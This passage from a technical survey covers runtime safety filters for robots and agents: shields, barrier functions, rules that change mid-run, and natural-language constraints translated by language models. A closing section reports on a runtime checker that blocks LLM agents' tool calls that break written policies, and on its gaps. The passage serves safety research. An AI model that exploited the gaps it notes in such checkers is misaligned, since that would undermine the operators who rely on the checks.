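A barrier function is more limited because it expresses a rule as a number that depends on the current state. For a rule about the past, such as a minimum time between valve changes, the designer has to add a timer to the state.

Neither kind of filter can enforce a vague rule such as "keep a respectful distance from visitors" until someone chooses the distance. After that, it is an ordinary safety rule, although the chosen distance may not suit every visitor or room.

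Rules about acceptable risk, such as a 1% limit on the chance of a collision, need a probabilistic shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) develops such shields.

Rules that require something to happen eventually, such as a robot visiting its charger, are also hard to enforce. No single action breaks such a rule, so a shield that blocks only rule-breaking actions would let the robot postpone the visit forever. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) handles these rules by gradually raising the probability of the actions that lead to the goal.

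Their shield works with policies that give each action a probability. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It also counts how many times the robot has passed the turn to the charger since last taking it, multiplies this count by an adjustable strength, and adds the result to the probability of taking that turn. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the policy turns with probability 0.05 and drives on with probability 0.95, and the strength is 0.1. After five missed turnings, the weight of turning is 0.05 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.55. The weights add up to 1.5, so the robot now has about a 37% chance of turning. The shield also removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.04, the robot has to turn after 228 misses at the latest, or after 23 if the strength is 1.

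A user can change the shield's strength while the robot is running, for example when its battery is low. The shield needs a graph of all possible moves but not their probabilities. Anand and colleagues demonstrate the shield with only one robot on a grid, so it is unclear how well it would work for a team.

### Rules about things the model leaves out

A designer may know how to write a rule but be unable to add it to an existing shield because the shield's model lacks the variables the rule needs. For example, the corridor model of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues records only the distance between the two robots, which has 11 possible values. It has no variable for colour, obstacles, or the cell a robot is in, so no formula about this model can express "avoid blue obstacles".

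To add the rule, the designer has to extend the abstraction. If the blue obstacles stay in known places, the designer only has to record both robots' cells, which gives 36 combinations, and forbid the cells with blue obstacles. If any of the six cells might hold a blue obstacle, there are 64 possible patterns of obstacles, which raises the number of combinations to 2,304. On a grid with 100 cells, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. The agents would also need a sensor that recognizes blue, and the shield's guarantee would depend on that sensor.

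To write a barrier function, the designer needs to know the distance to each blue obstacle and how the agent's actions change it. The fixed-obstacle formula of Cai and colleagues provides both once a camera has located the obstacles. A filter that keeps agents away from all obstacles already satisfies the rule of Wang and colleagues. The rule adds a constraint only if agents may normally touch or cross the blue objects, as with coloured floor tiles, or if blue objects require a larger safe distance.

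So the missing part in this example is mostly perception. A method that takes rules in plain language needs the same information about colour.

### A new rule for one robot can restrict the other

Even if the designer can write the rule and the model covers it, adding it to the old filter may not work. Suppose the blue robot is in cell 1 of the corridor and the orange one is in cell 2. Each has its own mask, so they do not need to communicate. A wall blocks blue from moving left. Blue's mask is {stay} and orange's is {stay, right}.

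A supervisor now adds the rule that blue must leave cell 1 at the next step. The table lists the three joint actions that avoid a collision.

| Joint action (blue, orange) | Old masks allow it | Blue leaves cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | yes | no |
| (stay, right) | yes | no |
| (right, right) | no | yes |

Removing every action that breaks the new rule from blue's mask would leave blue with no actions, because "stay" is the only action in that mask. The joint action (right, right) satisfies both rules, and the old masks exclude it only because blue could not rely on orange to move. The correct new masks are {right} for both robots, so a rule about blue alone also removes orange's option to stay.

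A centralized shield can easily add this rule. It lists all three safe joint actions, so it only has to remove the two in which blue stays.

Whether the obvious method works also depends on how the designer split the safe joint actions earlier. The masks {stay, right} for blue and {right} for orange would have been as permissive as the old ones, since each pair allows two joint actions. With those masks, removing "stay" from blue's mask would have given the correct result.

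The robots also have to change their masks at the same time. If blue switches to {right} while orange still has {stay, right}, orange may stay and blue will run into it. With one extra step, they could switch safely by having orange move right first and blue follow while orange is barred from turning back. Either way, they need some communication when the rule changes, even if they need none at other times.

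Rules that only forbid something are often easier to add. For example, the designer could add a ban on entering cell 4 to the original masks, because both allow "stay", which doesn't break the ban.

### How much of the filter has to change

With factored shields, some new rules affect only one region. If a rule bars agents from one cell, the designer only has to recompute the shield for the region containing that cell, which took less than two minutes in the 2021 experiments. But a region's shield is not tied to specific agents, so the designer may have to add the agents' identities before writing a rule that applies only to the blue agent. For a rule about agents on both sides of a border, the designer may have to redraw the regions.

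Some rules do not fit this design, such as one that requires a robot to leave its region at the next step. The region's shield cannot guarantee that the robot will leave, because the neighbouring region's shield may block it from entering.

In the ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues, if one car's guarantee becomes stricter but still includes the old one, the designer has to recompute only that car's shield, because the other cars' shields can still rely on the old guarantee. If the guarantee becomes weaker, the designer also has to recheck every shield that depends on it.

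In the method of Adalat and colleagues, changing one promise requires rechecking the whole contract on a model that contains all the agents.

Adding a rule to a learned barrier requires retraining it, which would take about three hours for GCBF+. The designer would then have to repeat the safety tests, because the earlier results would not apply to the new network.

A hand-designed barrier is the easiest filter to extend. If the designer has a suitable function h₂ for the new rule, the quadratic program, in the form that Guerrier and colleagues give, needs only one more inequality,

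a₂(x) + b₂(x)·u ≥ −κ₂(h₂(x)).

Adding a constraint to the program requires no retraining or long computation. If a robot controls its velocity directly and obstacles are stationary, the extended program always has a solution while the robot is inside the safe set, because standing still satisfies every constraint.

Robots that control their acceleration have no such guarantee. Two barriers that are each valid alone can still conflict, as when the robot in the aisle had to brake for the robot in front and speed up for the one behind. The designer therefore has to check the old and new barriers together.

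### Combining shields prepared in advance

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by preparing for many possible rules. The designer lists basic safety rules, and the program computes one shield for each before the robot starts. The rule in force at any moment may be any combination of them.

To combine two shields, the program first keeps only the actions that both permit. This may leave some states without any permitted action. Suppose a vehicle that cannot stop is approaching a fork, and one rule closes the left branch while another closes the right. Each shield lets the vehicle reach the fork because its own rule leaves one branch open, but when both rules apply, the vehicle has no permitted action there.

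The program therefore runs the usual backward search again, starting from the states without a permitted action. Corsi and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch for the combined rule. This search takes less time because it can ignore actions that any of the prepared shields already blocks.

The proof requires the most permissive shield for each basic rule. Blue's mask in the corridor was not the most permissive, because it excluded "right" in case orange stayed, so the same method does not work for masks already split between agents.

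In the experiments, a simulated robot drove among obstacles it could detect only at close range. The program divided the visible area into a grid and assigned a separate basic rule to an obstacle in each cell. The coarsest grid required 400 shields, while preparing a shield for every combination of rules would have required 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

| Grid | Building the model | Computing the shields |
|---|---|---|
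| coarse | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| medium | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| fine | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Corsi and colleagues tested each grid on 70 random navigation problems. The robot never broke the safety rule, but it sometimes got stuck. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it. Each step in the model lasts 0.1 seconds, so a robot moving in real time could not wait several seconds for each update.

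The method handles only combinations of the listed rules. If the designer prepared only for obstacles and a supervisor wants a limit on noise, the program has no shield for noise. For a team, each prepared shield would also have to cover all the agents that can affect one another, so the shields would still grow exponentially, as centralized shields do.

### Changing the rule while agents are moving

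A new rule may come too late for the current state. If a supervisor forbids the cell a robot is standing in, the robot is already breaking the rule. A vehicle may also be driving too fast to stop before an area that has just closed. In both cases the current state is outside the new shield's winning region, the set of states from which the rule can always be kept, so no shield or filter can guarantee the rule from that moment on.

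The designer then has to write a grace period into the rule, such as "leave the cell within five steps".

Corsi and colleagues solve a special case of this problem. Their robot discovers obstacles as it moves, so its rule keeps changing. Each shield treats everything outside the visible area as forbidden, which keeps the robot in space it has already seen to be free. If the next shield has no safe action for the robot's position, the robot keeps using the old one until a later shield covers its position. This is safe as long as the obstacles do not move. But if a supervisor closed an area that used to be open, the old shield would still let the robot stay there.

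Barrier functions handle this situation more smoothly. Suppose a robot that controls its velocity is 0.7 metres from a wall when the safe distance rises from 0.5 to 1 metre, so h becomes −0.3. With γ = 1 per second, the barrier condition makes the robot back away at 0.3 metres per second or more at first, and the shortfall halves about every 0.7 seconds. The robot breaks the new rule for a while, but it moves towards compliance if nothing blocks its way.

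Anand and colleagues let users add rules during a run, including new walls and new places to visit. Their guarantee still holds only if the robot is in the combined winning region of all the rules when the new rule is added. They note that most robots can retrace their path, so a new place to visit usually remains reachable. A new wall may block that path.

Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by changing contracts only between episodes, when the agents are back in a starting state that the new contract covers. This makes switching safe without new checks. But every contract in their library enforces the same global rule, so switching can add a new rule only if the designer has also certified contracts for it. A warehouse that runs all day also has no natural episodes, so its robots might have to return to known positions before each switch.

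### Filters with adjustable settings

Other recent methods adjust a filter during operation without changing the safety rule. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) describes several that keep h fixed and change κ. One of them, the rate-tunable barrier, adjusts κ so that several constraints still have a common solution.

Changing γ can make conflicting constraints compatible, as with the robot in the aisle. Suppose it must brake at 0.9 − 0.5γ or more to stay clear of the robot in front, and accelerate at 0.3 or more to stay clear of the one behind. With γ = 1, it would have to brake at 0.4 or more while accelerating, which is impossible. With γ = 3, the first constraint allows acceleration up to 0.6, so any acceleration between 0.3 and 0.6 satisfies both. But changing γ does not move the edge of the safe set, so it cannot add a rule.

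Some methods, including some for interacting agents, train a policy to choose these settings. The same paper warns that such a policy may make bad choices with too much confidence in conditions unlike its training data. These methods have few ways to reject a bad setting before it affects the filter.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, build a barrier from a known convex safe set. They measure how far the set would have to stretch or shrink for its edge to pass through the current state. One parameter controls how strongly the filter intervenes. On an electric motor drive, the filter needed at most 28 of the available 150 microseconds per step. If the system is outside the safe set, the filter brings it back towards the set, as long as disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

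A filter can also update its model of motion while the system runs. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026), the filter predicts where the system would go if a backup controller, certified beforehand by an engineer, took over. It estimates unknown quantities in the equations of motion, including how strongly the actuators respond, and adds a margin for possible error in those estimates. This could help when a floor becomes slippery, if the model includes that effect.

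Shields can also adapt to a changed environment. When a shield's assumptions about the environment turn out to be wrong, the method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs the specification and computes a new shield while the agent is running. It guarantees that safety rules and requirements that something eventually happens both continue to hold. Other shields learn an approximate model during training. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* notes that these shields could provide provable safety if the learned model came with a formal guarantee of its accuracy.

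*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) argues that computing shields fully automatically forces hard trade-offs between safety, adaptability, precision, expressiveness and scale. In its approach, experts define sound ways for the agent to draw conclusions about an uncertain model, and the agent learns to use them better. This makes the shield more adaptable but requires more expert work at the start.

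The table compares what the main methods can change with what the designer has to fix beforehand.

| Method | Can change | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | which of the prepared rules apply | model of motion, list of basic rules |
| Anand and colleagues | rules, strength of enforcement, available actions | graph of possible moves |
| Adalat and colleagues | contract, between episodes | global rule, library of contracts |
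| Rate-tunable barriers | κ | h |
| Wabersich and colleagues | strength of intervention | safe set |
| Daş and van Wijk | estimates of unknown quantities in the model | backup controller |

Of these methods, only those of Corsi and colleagues and Anand and colleagues let the rule change during a run, and both teams tested them with a single robot. Neither experiment covers the corridor problem, where a rule for one robot changes what another may do and both have to switch at the same moment.

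## Can rules written in plain language take their place?

Wang and colleagues want to let people state rules in ordinary English instead of writing a formula or a barrier function. In their method, SMALL (Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with natural Language constraints), language models estimate when an agent breaks a rule, and the agents learn to avoid doing so. They first released the work as a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version in March 2026, in the AI alignment track of the AAAI conference. They now call shields and barrier functions powerful tools where engineers can build them, but still consider them hard to adapt when rules are informal or change often.

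### From a sentence to a cost

In an ordinary constrained Markov game, the designer writes the cost function. SMALL derives it from a sentence in five steps:

1. **Condense the rule.** A large language model rewrites the rule as one short sentence without redundant details.
2. **Encode the rule.** A smaller language model turns this sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This encoder is a version of BERT, an older model for analysing text.
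3. **Describe the situation.** A hand-written program turns each agent's observation into text, such as a warning that the agent is on a water tile. The encoder turns this text into a vector too.
4. **Judge the situation.** Another language model reads the rule and the description and answers yes or no to the question of whether the agent has broken the rule.
5. **Calculate the cost.** The predicted cost for agent i is

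ĉᵢ = vᵢ · max(0, sᵢ),

where vᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and sᵢ measures how similar the two vectors are. If the similarity is 0.7, the cost is 0.7 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no".

A Lagrangian method then trains the agents on their rewards and these predicted costs. Wang and colleagues combine it with MAPPO and with HAPPO, a related algorithm for agents with different policies.

Before training the agents, the researchers fine-tune the encoder on sets of three sentences. One set contains two ways of telling robots to avoid blue circles and a warning not to collide with other robots. The loss is

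max(0, α + D(l₁, l₂) − D(l₁, l₃)),

where D is the distance between the vectors of two sentences, l₁ and l₂ have similar meanings, and l₃ has a different one. Suppose the margin α is 0.5, the two sentences about blue circles are 0.2 apart, and the collision warning is 0.4 from the first of them. The loss is then 0.3, and training moves the vectors until the warning is at least 0.5 further away than the paraphrase.

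The meaning of the budget d depends on the cost formula. With a hand-written cost of 1 per violation, d limits the expected number of violations. In SMALL, the same collision might have a cost of 0.5 under one wording of the rule and 0.8 under another, so a given budget allows more collisions under the first wording.

The language models also add computation during training. The judging model runs once per agent at each time step, or 2,000 times in a 1,000-step episode with two agents. The 2024 version used Llama3-8B for this, and the 2026 version uses Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model.

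During training, SMALL's agents incur a cost only after the judging model flags a violation. After training, they receive the rule's vector as an input, but nothing checks their actions. The constraint is therefore soft, like the penalties and budgets that filters are meant to improve on.

### Lava, blue circles and the Highway Code

Wang and colleagues also created a benchmark called LaMaSafe, with three simulated environments. The 2026 version added the highway.

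| Environment | Learning agents | Task | Rules | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 | find a ball each | avoid a named terrain and other agents | up to 300 |
| Goal | 2 or 4 | reach targets that move once reached | avoid blue circles and other agents | 1,000 |
| Highway | 5, among 5 other vehicles | drive fast without crashing | four rules from the UK Highway Code | 50 |

In the Goal environment, the agents control a simple point robot, a car or a four-legged "ant". The 2024 preprint lists the rules for the first two environments, with 83 sentences for Grid and 86 for Goal. Some of the Goal sentences are close to riddles, such as "Stay away from the tears of the sky", which is meant to refer to the blue circles.

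The lists contain many wordings of very few rules. Every Grid sentence allows lava and grass, forbids water and warns against collisions. This is odd because one of the two Grid layouts is lava with a single safe path through it, and that path matters only if lava is forbidden. Either the researchers also used rules they did not list, or this layout was easier than they describe.

The experiments test whether SMALL can handle unfamiliar wording, because the sentences used to fine-tune the encoder were separate from those used to train the agents. But they don't test, for either version, whether agents trained under one rule will follow a rule with a different meaning, which a supervisor would need to know before adding a rule. Without such a test, it is safest to assume that a new rule requires new training, as it does for a learned barrier.

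### Fewer violations, but not none

SMALL led to considerably fewer violations than plain MAPPO and HAPPO in all three environments. Rewards were mostly similar, but on the highway they were 10–15% lower in some cases. Wang and colleagues state that violations did not fall to zero and that the method gives no formal guarantee.

They also removed or altered parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table gives the results for two ants in the easiest layout. Each violation adds 1 to the cost, so lower is better.

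| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HAPPO | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.62 | 5.82 |
| Without the yes-or-no judgement | 5.12 | 4.78 |
| Without the hand-written descriptions | 7.89 | 9.62 |
| Without fine-tuning the encoder | 6.33 | 10.45 |
| With random vectors for the rules | 13.9 | 34.5 |

The full method reduced the cost by 74% and the reward by about 7%. Without the yes-or-no judgement, the cost was slightly lower, by an amount well within the spread between runs, and the reward fell by more than half. The reward probably fell because a description of a nearby blue circle resembles a rule about blue circles even if the agent has not touched one. Using similarity alone therefore penalizes agents for being near a hazard, and they become too cautious to reach their targets.

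The 2026 version includes a variant without the judging model, which sounds like the same change but had a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 10.8. This is hard to reconcile with the previous result, and the researchers do not explain how the two changes differ.

The result with random vectors is evidence that SMALL's improvement comes from understanding language, but not the proof that Wang and colleagues take it to be. If the random vector also enters the cost formula, its similarity to any description will be close to zero, and so will the predicted cost. The agents would then have almost no penalty to learn from, whether or not they can use the rule's wording.

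The main comparison also favours SMALL, because plain MAPPO and HAPPO receive the rule's vector as an input but no penalty for breaking the rule. Only the 2024 preprint includes a more demanding test, in which Wang and colleagues compared SMALL with Lagrangian versions of both algorithms that learned from the true cost. With four ants in the hardest layout, SMALL's costs were similar or slightly higher. This is the best evidence for the method, because it suggests that a cost derived from a sentence can work about as well as one written by a programmer.

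Neither version compares SMALL with a shield or a barrier function, although most of its rules would be easy to write for one. A shield can forbid water tiles as it forbids any other cell, and the barrier for a fixed obstacle covers blue circles. Wang and colleagues mention "keep left unless overtaking" as a typical traffic rule, and in temporal logic it is

□(¬overtaking → left lane).

The rule about blue circles is just as simple for the ant, but a barrier function is harder to apply because it would need a model of how a walking robot moves. SMALL does not need such a model.

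SMALL needs different prior knowledge. The program that describes each situation must cover everything a rule might refer to, so its designer has to anticipate hazards, much as the designer of a shield's model does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this program is hand-engineered and brittle, and suggest replacing it with a learned one. They also note that the benchmark mainly covers local rules and rules about pairs of agents, and leaves out rules for whole teams, such as limits on shared resources.

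Several related methods for single agents also turn text into costs or predictions of what is forbidden. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained an interpreter to predict forbidden states from a written rule. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, developed a single-agent predecessor of SMALL, and two of them also worked on SMALL. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, also try to avoid writing a cost function for every rule. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes the same approach for agents that produce text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data".

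### Translating a sentence into temporal logic

A language model can also translate a rule once, and a conventional filter then enforces it without using the language model to check individual actions. In their 2026 version, Wang and colleagues themselves suggest adding shields or barrier functions to SMALL.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built for robots that follow plans from a language model. A person states the rules in English, and GPT-4 translates each into linear temporal logic. An expert checks the formulas, and a program combines them into an automaton. Whenever the planner proposes an action that would break a rule, the system blocks it, sends the planner an explanation and prompts it for another action.

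The researchers tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot could enter rooms. The other also covered how the robot handled objects, such as requiring it to close the fridge after opening it. The safety rate is the share of runs in which the robot broke no rule.

| System | Rooms: safety | Rooms: success | Objects: safety | Objects: success |
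|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Filter with unchecked translations | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Filter with expert-checked translations | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the prompt helped much less than enforcing them. On a real robot with up to ten rules, the planner with the rules in its prompt was safe in 34% of runs, while the checked filter was safe in 100%. That test assumed the checked formulas were correct and the robot had no mechanical failures.

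The difference between the last two rows comes from translation errors. The filter enforces a wrong formula as reliably as a right one, so its guarantee covers the translated rule and not the one the person intended.

One of the paper's own examples shows how small the difference can be. The system translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" as

¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer),

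where U means "until". In standard temporal logic, this "until" also requires the second part to happen eventually. A robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone obeys the English sentence but not the formula. "Weak until", which has no such requirement, would match the sentence better, and Yang and colleagues use it for similar rules elsewhere in the paper.

An expert might catch this error, and Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. But plain language is much less appealing if every new rule needs an expert. A warehouse supervisor could state a rule, but the robots couldn't safely use it until someone who can read temporal logic had checked it.

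Without checks, errors accumulate as people add rules. If a model translates each rule correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it translates a set of five rules without error only 77% of the time, and a set of ten only 60% of the time.

Translations by newer language models still need checking. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate instructions into signal temporal logic, a related language for quantities that change over time, and people trained in formal methods check both the syntax and the meaning. Translation is still an active research topic, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) cites more than a dozen works on it, including one with "conformal correctness guarantees". Conformal methods use examples with known answers to limit how often a model makes mistakes on similar ones. This limits the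 error rate over many sentences, but the translation of a particular rule may still be wrong.

### Translating a sentence into a barrier

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose the rules a robot arm needs, so that nobody has to state them. The system first uses cameras to map the objects around the arm. It then prompts GPT-4o with questions about each object and the one the arm is holding. For a cup of water and a laptop, the resulting rules are that the cup must not be above the laptop, the arm should be careful near the laptop, and the cup must stay upright.

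The system turns these answers into parts of a barrier filter:

- For "not above the laptop", a program fits a smooth surface around the laptop and extends it upwards. The barrier h is zero on this surface and positive outside it.
- For "careful", the filter uses a stricter function κ. In one demonstration, it changes from h² to h²/4, so the arm may approach the boundary only a quarter as fast.
- For "upright", the quadratic program adds a penalty for rotation. This is a soft constraint, which the researchers chose so that the program would be less likely to have no solution.

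The researchers tested the language model on more than 50 known rules. When they asked about one relationship at a time, it found 99% of the rules, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. For a set of 50, this would mean about 33 unnecessary rules. These extra rules make the arm more cautious than it needs to be, which is usually better than missing a rule. When the researchers asked for all the rules at once, the model found only 78% of them, and only 29% of those it proposed were correct. The researchers adjusted the final prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so accuracy on new scenes may be lower.

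In 40 test movements on a real arm, Brunke and colleagues recorded no violations with the full filter. A filter for collisions alone allowed violations in 65% of time steps when the arm carried a cup of water near books. But the researchers counted only violations of the rules that the language model had generated, so a danger those rules did not cover would not appear in these results.

In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) let users give rules to a mobile robot while it works. GPT-4o fills in a form with the type of rule, the objects it concerns, a safe distance and speed limits. For a vague rule such as "be quiet around the patient's bed", the model sets the numbers that a designer would otherwise have to choose. If the rule is too unclear, it asks the user to clarify. When tested on 12 instructions, five times each, it filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked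 for clarification the other 8 times.

That is encouraging, since asking is much safer than guessing wrong. But 12 instructions is a small sample, and correct forms do not guarantee correct behaviour. In simulation, the robot followed rules about forbidden areas in every run. When it had to combine rules, such as avoiding a table and moving slowly on a carpet, it broke a rule in 7% of runs and reached its goal safely in 73%. The robot received all instructions at the start of each run, so the simulations did not test rules that change while it is moving.

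The filter is also weaker than a barrier function with a proof. It simulates random action sequences over a short period and chooses a safe one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not formally guarantee lasting safety, but argue it works well in practice because the robot can stop within a few steps. Recognition errors can also cause failures. If the camera doesn't detect a desk, the filter cannot keep the robot from driving under it, even if the language model understood the rule.

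### One sentence for several robots

Each of these experiments involves a single robot. In a team, a rule for one robot can restrict another, even if a language model translates the rule perfectly. A model could easily translate the order for the blue robot to leave its cell in the corridor, but both robots would still need new masks.

The robots also have to use the same translation. Suppose a supervisor tells two robots that whichever is closer to a door goes first. If each robot translates the sentence separately, one may measure the distance from its centre and the other from its front edge. Both may then calculate that they have priority, even though each is following its own formula correctly. Translating the sentence once and sending the same formula to every robot avoids this conflict, but a translation mistake would then affect the whole team.

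The planner in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, which uses GCBF+ as its controller, takes formulas in the same logic that T3 Planner produces, so connecting a translator to it seems feasible. The combined system would have both the translator's errors and the approximate safety of a learned barrier.

### Checking agents that use software tools

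Language-model agents that use software tools, such as customer service programs, usually work in environments for which nobody has a finite model. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each tool call against the history of the agent's actions. A developer writes rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". Before each call, a solver checks whether it would break a rule, and if it would, the agent has to try again. On tests with retail and airline tasks, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both completed slightly more tasks. No call that breaks a written rule will go through, provided the checker receives correct information about the tools. But without a model of what may happen next, the checker cannot compute a winning region, so it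 may permit a call after which the agent can no longer complete its task within the rules. That is acceptable for rules that an agent can always keep by doing nothing, but not for a rule that requires a later action whose success depends on someone else. The paper also reports that leading language models can translate English policies into its rule language, which again leaves open whether the written rule matches the intended one. *MENTOR* (2026) also applies shielding to agents that use tools.
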